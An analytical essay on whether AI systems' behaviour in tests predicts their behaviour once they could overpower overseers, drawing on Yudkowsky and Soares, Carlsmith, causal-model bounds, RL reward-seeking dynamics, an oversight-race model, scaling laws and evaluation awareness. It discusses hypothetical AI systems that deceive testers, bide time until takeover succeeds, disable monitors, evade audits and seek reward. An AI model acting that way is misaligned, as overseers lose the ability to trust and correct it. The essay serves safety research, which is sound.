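Developers can safely test an AI system only while it is unable to overpower the people overseeing it. Once it can, they have to rely on it not to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call these two situations Before and After in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares, who oppose building superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at virtually everything), argue that the two are different regimes because only a system in After correctly sees that it has a realistic chance of taking over. They compare this to trying out a co-worker as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. He knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

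Developers could fake the opportunity, for instance by convincing a system that it controls a weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system foolish enough to believe this is not the one that matters, and that hearing about a weapon differs from building one and understanding it in detail. Predicting how a system will behave in the real situation from how it behaved in the faked one depends on a theory of how AI systems think, and nobody can test that theory in advance. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but credit this to strong predictive theories that AI research lacks.

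In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to get an AI system to behave well on dangerous inputs, meaning situations in which it could successfully go rogue, by training and testing it on safe ones. Carlsmith doesn't think the difference between safe and dangerous inputs makes this hopeless in itself. He is confident, for example, that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. The system also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.

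But Carlsmith lists five difficulties that make the leap harder for AI. Developers can't always tell whether behaviour on safe inputs is good, and when they can, they may not know how to improve it. They can't test some safe situations, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. A system may deliberately mislead its testers, and its internal workings are hard to understand. Safe inputs also become scarcer as capability grows, since a system good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

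### Whether small steps would reveal the boundary

A gradualist would reply that capability grows in increments. Systems able to steal a little money or disable one monitor would come before one that could overthrow its overseers. Developers could watch how each system uses its limited power, fix what goes wrong and then allow slightly more, so no step would take them far beyond what they had tested. Carlsmith adds that a successful first leap is evidence that the method works, and that developers can study similar transitions on safe inputs. For example, they could observe how behaviour changes when a system first gets the chance to cheat unnoticed on a harmless task.

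Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics as a warning, but it also illustrates this reply. The theory passed a huge number of tests with only small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, yet it gradually fails as objects approach the speed of light. At 10% of the speed of light, Newton's formula understates an object's kinetic energy by less than 1%, while at 90% it gives less than a third of the true value. Engineers who launched faster and faster probes would notice the error long before it became serious. The warning applies if the first fast launch has to succeed.

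A gradual increase in power can still cause an abrupt change in behaviour. Suppose a system would gain G by taking over and lose L by trying and failing, and it estimates its chance of success as s. If it simply weighs these against each other, it tries when

s · G > (1 − s) · L, that is, when s > L/(G + L)

If G and L are equal, the system obeys when s is 1%, 10% or 49%, and rebels at 51%. If testers raised s in a hundred small steps but kept it below 50%, the system would pass every test, much as laminar flow in a pipe survives any number of very small disturbances.

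Gradualists can answer that such a system should also want smaller prizes, which it could win much earlier. Whether it would try for them depends on its patience. A patient system would not steal a small sum if getting caught would ruin a later chance at far more. But some systems might misjudge their chances and fail in ways that people notice.

The two sides therefore rely on different assumptions about the boundary. Gradualists assume that each new system is a small step from the last and that errors become visible while people can still recover from them, much as a spring loaded just past its yield point stretches only slightly too far. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that at least one important change occurs only when the opportunity is real, the way a glass rod snaps without first bending. Failed attempts by AI systems at small gains would support the gradualists. A lack of such attempts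 would settle little, because a system waiting for a real opportunity would look the same as a safe one.

### What behaviour reveals about a world model

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, make the question precise by assuming that an AI system acts as if it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to a causal world model. Such a model is a set of mechanisms that determine each variable from other variables and from unobserved factors. The assumption is only that this description reproduces the system's choices, not that its internal workings look like this.

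They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in its training environment. In symbols, for every decision d,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

where V stands for all the variables, P_d for their true probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the system's world model. An observer who has seen the results of every decision can then predict what the system will do in the training environment. The difficulty starts with an intervention, which fixes a variable at some value z regardless of its usual causes. World models that agree about everything in the training environment may disagree about the effects of an intervention.

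Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability. A system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every world model that fits the observations, some alternative is better. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

#### Two world models and opposite treatments

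In their example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, Z, is scored as 0 or 1, and the system tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. For every 100 patients given each treatment, the outcomes are as follows:

| | Z = 1, healthy | Z = 1, ill | Z = 0, healthy | Z = 0, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

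Now suppose that all the patients take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both match every number in the table but disagree about the share of patients who would be healthy with the drug:

| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

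The disagreement comes from patients whose Z would otherwise be 0. One fifth of all patients, for instance, naturally have Z = 0 and stay ill under either treatment. The drug makes them healthy when combined with treatment 1 in the first world model, and with treatment 0 in the second. Nobody has seen these patients with Z = 1, so the observer can't tell which world model the system has.

The same reasoning gives the limits of what the observer can infer. The drug changes nothing for the 40 patients in each 100 who would have had Z = 1 anyway, so their outcomes are known. The other 60 might all be healthy or all be ill. Treatment 0 could succeed for 20% to 80% of patients, and treatment 1 for 40% to 100%. Treatment 1's success rate could be as much as 0.4 below treatment 0's (0.4 − 0.8), and treatment 0's could be as much as 0.8 below treatment 1's (0.2 − 1.0). These are the paper's lower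 bounds of −0.4 and −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these bounds were above zero.

Theorem 1 of the paper extends this to cases where the system also knows some context c, such as the patient's age. Three quantities matter for each decision d, all of which the observer can measure:

- a, the share of cases that have both context c and value z
- m, the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1
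- u, the share of cases that the intervention would change, and whose outcomes are therefore unknown

The lowest and highest average utility that the system could expect from d after the intervention are then

worst(d) = m · a / (a + u)

best(d) = (m · a + u) / (a + u) The system is weakly predictable in context c if and only if worst(d) > best(d′) for some pair of decisions, in which case it will not choose d′. If no pair satisfies the inequality, then for any two decisions there are world models that fit all the observations but rank them in opposite orders.

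The theorem has a simple consequence when there is no context and the decision doesn't affect Z. Suppose a share p of the tested cases already had the value z, and that decisions d and d′ succeeded in shares q and q′ of those cases. The observer can rule out d′ only if

q − q′ > (1 − p)/p

If p is 90%, a difference of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If p is 60%, the difference has to exceed about 67 points. If p is 50% or less, no difference is large enough. Genuine chances to escape human control would be extremely rare in tests, so p would be close to zero. The bounds would then be close to −1, their value when there are no observations.

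This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that good behaviour in tests is not enough by itself. But the bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, including very strange ones, so they don't show that a surprising choice is likely. Gradualists can also cite another of the paper's theorems, which shows that the bounds tighten if the system is grounded in several environments, including some where experimenters have fixed some variables.

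The type of change matters too. If the system has no information about how the mechanism behind some variable has changed, only that it has, the observer can't rule out any decision. Data on the new cases can help. In a variation of the example, the system is used on older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1 instead of 40%. The bound on treatment 1's advantage is then −0.55, but the bound for treatment 0 is still −1.

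#### Weaker assumptions about competence and goals

These results assume that the system predicts the effects of its decisions perfectly, always picks the best one, and pursues the utility that the observer measures. Bellot and colleagues relax each assumption. The table shows the effect on the original example of relaxing the first and the third:

| What the observer can assume | Lower bound, treatment 1 over 0 | Lower bound, treatment 0 over 1 |
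|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's probabilities are slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees for at least 90% of healthy patients | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system's goal may have nothing to do with health | −1 | −1 |

To allow for imperfect choices, the observer rules out a decision only if another beats it by some margin λ. If λ is 0.2, a guaranteed advantage of 0.1 is no longer enough.

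The assumption about goals is the hardest to defend in the cases that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. A system that wanted power might pursue health in every test because doing so kept it in use, and the observer would have no basis for the 90% figure. The theorem also assumes that the system chooses optimally, and one that doesn't may be easier or harder to predict than the theorem suggests. It may be easier if it has learned to recommend treatment 1 out of habit, and harder if a new situation confuses it and it chooses something that its own world model rates poorly. The bounds are least suited to systems that don't reason well from their world models.

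#### Information from inside the system

More observations of the same kind wouldn't help in the medical example, because the table already gives exact probabilities, but a single fact about the causal structure of the system's world model would make the system strongly predictable. Suppose researchers learned that the world model contains no hidden factor affecting both blood pressure and health. Patients who happened to have Z = 1 would then be a fair guide to patients whose Z the drug had set to 1. Among the patients who happened to have Z = 1, half were healthy after treatment 0 and all were healthy after treatment 1, so the system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, that a measured variable accounts for the link between blood pressure and health, also tightens the bounds.

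Carlsmith describes several ways to get this kind of information, including interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, and building AI agents from parts whose communications people can read. He also expects a great deal from behavioural experiments much larger than psychologists can run on humans. Researchers could test a system on huge numbers of safe inputs and isolate the variables that trigger a bad behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system's internal workings may change a lot as it becomes superintelligent, and that any successors it designs may differ further. Even with an accurate account of one system's world model, researchers would then need a theory of how world models change.

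### Training variety as an axis of validity

A behavioural model can also fail because developers have trained a new system differently. Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations of today's systems can't show what the next generation will do. It therefore shifted its research towards how trends in training shape behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the pressures that make a trait, or recurring feature of behaviour, more or less common during training. The aim is to measure and test explanations that researchers have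 mostly debated in words. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach that shows how selection of this kind works. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to study natural selection. In the simplest case, training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, and then

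change in the trait's frequency = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 10% of attempts show a trait and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest earn 0.5. The covariance between trait and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027 and the average reward is 0.53, so one round of training raises the trait's frequency by about 5 percentage points, to 15%. The trait need not cause the higher reward. In the paper's experiments, reward depended on the hidden quality of each answer, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked both changes closely. A trait could not spread if no available answer displayed it.

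A simple count shows why the variety of training environments might matter. Suppose a system makes 10,000 training attempts. In 1% of them, it reasons about how the grader will score the answer (reward-seeking), and in the rest it practises a trick specific to the environment. With one environment, the trick gets 9,900 attempts and reward-seeking gets 100. With 1,000 environments, each trick gets only about ten attempts, while reward-seeking still gets 100, provided that practice in one environment carries over to the others. In this simplified count, reward-seeking and each trick get equal practice at 99 environments. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, equal practice would require about ten times as many environments.

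*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, treats the same question in more mathematical detail. Its toy model tracks how often a system uses reward-seeking reasoning and how well it scores with that reasoning and with local skills alone. Each skill improves faster the more the system uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win over local skills if it scores better from the start and local skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments makes reward-seeking more likely to win if it gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do.

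The result is a regime map whose axes are the initial frequency of reward-seeking and the number of training environments. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments are needed before it takes over, and the boundary is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A behavioural model fitted to narrowly trained systems could be accurate up to this boundary and fail beyond it, even if the developers tested systems on both sides with the same tasks.

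There are no reliable numbers for the boundary yet. The essay lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that each attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking and that local skills do not improve reward-seeking attempts. A reader pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments, so varied training should favour useful general skills as well as reward-seeking. Not every system trained this way shows the trait, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on the open language model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

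The axes are also hard to measure. A thousand nearly identical puzzles add little variety, because one trick may solve them all. To measure variety, researchers would have to measure how far skills transfer between environments. The initial frequency could be too low to estimate without millions of samples. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small language models in which researchers can set these quantities and check whether the predicted boundary appears.

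### A ratio of capability to oversight

An equivalent of the Reynolds number for AI might compare the growth of capability with the growth of oversight. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a mathematical model of the race between the two. The model divides the AI work used to build future systems into cooperative work, which tends to make the next generation easier to oversee, and uncooperative work, which makes it harder. Each kind of work produces more of its own kind. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which the group calls leakage, while monitoring and audits find and correct some of the misbehaviour.

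The model contains a dimensionless ratio, A/H₀, which is AI labour divided by the current human labour in AI development. At a ratio of 1, removing the AI labour would roughly halve the rate of progress. But the ratio doesn't determine whether a run succeeds or fails. Uncooperative behaviour passes 20% when A/H₀ is about 10 in the median failing run and about 2 in the fastest, and it stays below 10% in successful runs. The ratio measures how far the transition to AI labour has gone, so it is more like distance along the pipe than like the Reynolds number.

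A much simpler version of the race does produce a deciding ratio. Let x be the uncooperative share of AI work, ℓ the leakage rate, r the extra rate at which uncooperative work spreads, and c the rate of correction when all other work is cooperative. Since only cooperative work leaks or corrects,

dx/dt = (1 − x) · [ℓ − (c − r) · x]

If (c − r)/ℓ is greater than 1, the uncooperative share settles at ℓ/(c − r). Otherwise it rises until all the work is uncooperative. With ℓ = 2, c = 8 and r = 0, in percent per month, the share settles at 25%. Halving the leakage ℓ lowers it to 12.5%. With ℓ back at 2, raising r to 4 doubles the share from 25% to 50%, and raising r to 6 makes oversight fail completely. Turbulence in a pipe has a similar threshold, because it persists only if turbulent puffs multiply faster than they disappear.

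EleutherAI's fuller model also settles at about 25% under its central assumptions. Halving the leakage would bring that to just under 10%, the group's somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk, and so would making detection and repair three to six times as effective. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough to include both success and failure.

To calculate such a ratio for real systems, researchers would have to measure three rates:

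- **Leakage:** how often well-intentioned development produces systems that make their successors harder to oversee.
- **Spread:** how many further uncooperative systems each one gives rise to, for instance through contaminated training data or by copying itself.
- **Correction:** what share of misbehaviour audits catch, and how quickly developers fix it.

An engineer can measure a fluid's viscosity without knowing whether the flow is turbulent, but all three of these rates depend on audits, which uncooperative systems may evade. The measurements could therefore be least accurate when the danger is greatest. EleutherAI suggests applying new audits to old systems to estimate how much the earlier audits missed. It predicts that newer audits find more misbehaviour in the same system, and Anthropic's published reports on its own systems already support this.

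In the group's simulations, failure is usually smooth, without a single moment when people hand over control. This fits the gradualist view, but a model of slowly changing shares of work is poorly suited to representing a system that cooperates until it expects to win. Smooth change can also be fast, since by simple extrapolation AI labour would grow from equalling human labour to ten times as much in about 1.4 years. Observed misbehaviour often rises before control is lost, but every successful run has a failing counterpart that looks almost the same.

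Dividing any two rates gives a ratio without units, so having no units doesn't make a ratio useful. The Reynolds number is useful because engineers can use it to apply results from one pipe to another. For a ratio of correction to spread and leakage to be useful in the same way, different developers' systems would need to reach similar levels of uncooperative behaviour whenever their ratios were equal.

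## Trends across AI systems and the variable to extrapolate along

No theory yet gives AI systems an equivalent of the Reynolds number for pipe flow, so people usually predict the next system by extrapolating a trend from earlier ones. The forecast can depend on which variable they extrapolate along. Suppose systems released in three successive years cheat on 2%, 4% and 8% of tasks, and each took ten times as much computation to train as the one before. A fourth system will come out a year after the third and use the same amount of computation as the third. The trend against release date predicts that it will cheat on 16% of tasks, while the trend against computation predicts 8%. Both trends fit the first three systems perfectly because release date and computation rose together.

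### Six candidates for the horizontal axis

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%, and a loss of 1.9 to about 15%.

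| Variable | What it measures | What it mixes in or leaves out | Known before the system exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Time | Mixes together everything that developers changed in the meantime | Roughly |
| Parameter count | Number of adjustable values in the network | Leaves out the amount and quality of training text | Yes, to the developer |
| Training compute | Number of arithmetic operations used in training | Leaves out data quality and better methods, and often post-training | Yes, to the developer |
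| Pretraining loss | Errors in predicting text | Depends on which text, and leaves out post-training | Not exactly, but smaller runs allow a forecast |
| Composite capability index | What scores on many tests have in common | Depends on the choice of tests, and hides uneven skills | No |
| Length of tasks completed | How long a person would need for tasks that the system completes, say, half the time | Mixes length with difficulty, and depends on the tasks and tools | No |

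A developer can choose a system's compute years ahead, but compute is only indirectly related to behaviour. A capability index is more directly related, but using it to predict a future system's behaviour requires forecasting the index first, and any error in that forecast carries over into the prediction.

Parameter count has already misled people. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that LLaMA-13B could outperform GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, even though LLaMA-13B has 13 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. LLaMA-13B also took less compute to train. It did better because its developers used more text and filtered it better.

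### What a good variable should do

A family is a set of systems that one developer trains in much the same way at different sizes. A variable is a good basis for extrapolation if it has these properties:

- Systems from different families fall on one curve when plotted against it, as pipes of different widths do when engineers plot friction against the Reynolds number.
- It has a causal link to the behaviour, so that changing the variable would change the behaviour.
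- It doesn't saturate. A test on which every strong system scores 99% can't tell those systems apart.
- A trend fitted to older systems predicts newer ones that the analyst held back.

The invented systems below illustrate the first property. Families A and B learned from the same text, but B's developer used a more efficient method.

| System | Training compute (operations) | Pretraining loss | Exam score |
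|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10²² | 2.3 | 25% |
| A2 | 10²³ | 2.1 | 35% |
| A3 | 10²⁴ | 1.9 | 55% |
| B1 | 10²² | 2.1 | 35% |
| B2 | 10²³ | 1.9 | 55% |
| B3 | 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 75% |

The two families score differently at the same compute, with 10²³ operations giving 35% in one and 55% in the other. At the same loss, their scores match wherever their ranges of loss overlap. The developer of family A can therefore use family B's results to forecast the score of a larger system. Loss in family A falls by 0.2 for every tenfold increase in compute, so a fourth system trained with 10²⁵ operations should reach a loss of 1.7. B3 scored 75% at that loss, so the new system should score about the same. This forecast extrapolates the loss but not the relation between loss and score.

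If model families do not fall on one curve, an analyst can fit a separate curve to each. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work for ignoring systematic differences between families, and builds them into its scaling law. However, a new family's curve is unknown until somebody has tested a few of its members. An analyst can also rank candidate variables by the information they share with the outcome, as in fluid mechanics, but the ranking holds only for systems like those already sampled.

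### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger systems have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the smaller systems.

Rylan Schaeffer and co-workers replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a system gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

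| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument that the loss and the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly and predictably even where accuracy jumps. On this account, steady progress on tokens looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden leap because the vertical axis shows accuracy.

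Du and colleagues instead plotted test scores against pretraining loss. They pretrained more than 30 language models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, always on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had seen. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

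Smoother scoring did not remove the threshold. On MMLU, the probability that systems assigned to the correct choice also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, another smooth measure, improved earlier, although Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement need not mean better performance on the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes Schaeffer's explanation, listing tasks where jumps remain, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. Schaeffer's point therefore explains only some of the jumps. Plotting scores against loss put systems of different sizes on one curve, but systems with a loss above 2.2 still gave no sign of the coming rise in MMLU scores, just as light loads give no sign that a spring will yield.

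The common curve also depends on the training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that systems with equal loss have similar capabilities even when researchers randomise the network's design, as long as the mix of pretraining data stays the same. Adding more code to the mix may move a system to a different curve.

### How often downstream scaling laws hold

A downstream scaling law predicts the score on a particular task from a training run's size or loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

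To compare systems trained on different text, researchers have to measure every system's loss on the same text, called the validation data. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of validation data can reverse a conclusion. Systems trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a question-answering test, than systems trained on the C4 collection when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but C4 looked better when loss was measured on computer code. Each choice of validation data thus gives a different loss variable, and nobody knows in advance which one to extrapolate along.

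Trends also changed between projects. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while another's followed a clean curve. The projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's results showed no trend only because its systems covered too narrow a range of losses, so some apparent failures of scaling laws are due to insufficient data. The 39% figure comes from a single project's systems and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate.

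Averaging the loss over tokens may be part of the problem. If one system has a loss of 2 on each of two tokens and another has losses of 1 and 3, their average loss is the same. But the first system gave each token a probability of about 14%, while the second gave them 37% and 5%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast a model's accuracy from its individual token probabilities and its accuracy so far. After seeing the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. Conventional laws that fit an S-shaped curve to the average loss had an error of 3.6 points, even when given the true future loss. The conventional laws' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

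These results support using more than the average loss. But the network forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, so it can't predict what a system will do before training starts.

Compute may be a better axis than these failures suggest. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular tests follows a predictable curve against training compute, without using the loss. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, describe such results as coming from controlled conditions. A developer who changes only the scale of training may well get a reliable law, but an outsider comparing many developers' systems has less reason to expect one.

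### A compute trend that held for reasoning puzzles but not for mathematics

Zhang and colleagues tested how a compute trend changes as methods improve. They collected scores on six tests for thousands of post-trained systems with downloadable weights. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of systems fall below. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the systems from one period, usually three months, and checked it against systems from the next.

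On four of the tests, which cover scientific knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer systems below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This measure barely penalises a curve that is far too high, because even with every system below it, the curve would miss by only 2 points. The researchers therefore also used a score that penalises curves for being too high. Averaged over all six tests, that score was about 21% better for the compute curve than for a flat line that ignored compute.

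The boundary moved most on a set of hard competition problems called MATH Level 5. In a separate analysis by parameter count, Zhang and colleagues estimated that, between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter system rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of the gain may come from training systems of the same size on more text, which takes more compute. But the boundary plotted against compute moved too, so better methods probably mattered. A trend fitted early on to parameter count or compute would have badly underestimated how well later systems did at mathematics.

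In the terms used for other sciences, this was a change in the relation between compute and score. Zhang and colleagues deliberately excluded the other kind of change, a move outside the observed range of compute, by comparing periods only over the range that both covered. Their test shows how quickly a trend goes out of date, but the next large system will usually use more compute than any system on which the trend has been checked.

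They also looked for a composite index. Three statistical factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the six tests, and only the largest factor rose clearly with compute. This fits the approach of Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, who in 2024 inferred a few underlying capabilities from the published scores of many existing systems instead of training new ones. Such "observational" scaling needs little compute and covers many model families. However, an index built around the largest factor would be of little use for predicting behaviour that depends on the other two.

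### Evaluation awareness and parameter count

All these trends concern what systems can do. Evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested, also bears directly on dispositions because it may change how the system behaves in tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looks for evaluation awareness in systems' internal activity. The researchers showed each system prompts that resembled tests and prompts that resembled ordinary use, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two at every layer. They measured how well that difference separated the two kinds of prompt in a second set. For each system, they took the layer whose AUROC was farthest from 0.5, the value for guessing, and plotted that distance against parameter count. They report a power law, in which multiplying the parameter count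 by a given factor always multiplies the distance by a fixed factor.

The sample is small. The paper reports 15 systems with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but names only ten in the four families it analyses: five from Gemma, two each from Llama and Phi, and one from GPT-OSS. Only Gemma has enough members to show the shape of a curve, since a power law can fit any two points.

The researchers also excluded a fifth family, Qwen, in which awareness did not increase with size. They attribute this to earlier exposure to test questions, which is possible. But they kept the largest Gemma system, which showed an oddity similar to that of one Qwen system. With Qwen included, the families do not fall on one curve.

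The measurement gives further reasons to doubt the trend. Changing the template that formats a conversation substantially changed the result for GPT-OSS-20B, with no change in the model's size. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives them more chances of a high score. And a power law of this kind can't continue for long, because the distance can't exceed 0.5. If the distance were 0.2 at 1 billion parameters and grew by half with every tenfold increase in size, it would be 0.45 at 100 billion and 0.68 at a trillion.

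The study gives some reason to expect larger systems in the same family to show stronger signs of evaluation awareness. It doesn't support a numerical forecast for a new system, especially because many leading systems use only part of their network for each token, which makes it unclear which parameters to count.

### Incoherence depends on the task as well as the system

A system that fails may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving systems the same task at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

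error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of a system's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a small system has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.05 for each. The larger system has a quarter of the total error, but its incoherence is 50%, compared with 25% for the smaller one.

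In one experiment, Qwen3 systems with up to 32 billion parameters answered MMLU questions, which were grouped by how long the largest system reasoned about them. Larger systems made more consistent errors on the easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. A single plot of incoherence against size could therefore slope up or down depending on the mix of questions.

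The length of a system's reasoning predicted incoherence better than its size did. The pattern appeared in every leading system tested, and even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were less consistent with one another. But raising the limit on how long systems could reason slightly reduced incoherence for all but one system. Unusually long reasoning seems to be a sign that a system is struggling, while extra room to reason may help it correct itself. Reasoning length is therefore useful for predicting incoherence, even though it lacks the causal link that the correlation suggests. It is also unknown until the system attempts the task.

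Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems working on complex tasks will tend to fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers, where they think developers had specified the training objective well. They expect consistent errors to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing, the situation that most worries people who fear AI takeover.

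### Ability relative to the demands of the task

The variable to extrapolate along can include features of the task as well as the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of trips. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, while the failures of two others follow no simple pattern. Despite the identical success rates, a passenger who knows the route and the weather can predict failures for only some of the systems.

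Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's ability on each scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, so abilities and demands have the same units.

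For a single kind of demand, psychologists use the formula

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability, b is the demand and a sets how sharply success falls. If a is 2, the chance is 88% when ability exceeds demand by one level, 50% when they are equal and 12% when ability is one level short. Only the difference matters, so a strong system with a hard task can occupy the same point as a weak system with an easy one.

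One system in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the system answered 90.5% of the test correctly. It scored 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where typical demands are around 4 and sometimes 5. The difference in demands explains how the same system can score so differently on two tests meant to measure mathematical reasoning.

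For each of 15 systems, the researchers also trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether the system would answer it correctly. Their 2025 preprint reports these average AUROCs:

| Questions being predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

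The decline is gradual, and predictors that used the wording of questions instead of their demands lost more accuracy. But on new benchmarks the decline was steepest for reasoning systems, which most resemble today's leading systems. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports about 88% prediction accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks. That figure is close to the preprint's AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those systems on familiar tasks, but an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are right.

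Demand scales are most useful for predicting how an existing system will do on a new task, because a developer can rate a question's demands before any system attempts it. A future system's abilities can't be measured yet, so the developer still has to extrapolate each one along compute or one of the other variables.

### Ideal bands for dispositions

More ability almost never makes a system worse at a task, but a disposition can be too strong or too weak. A financial adviser who avoids every risk does badly, and so does one who avoids none. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore replace the single demand level with an ideal band from l to u. If θ is now the strength of the disposition, then

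chance of success = A / [(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) · (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))]

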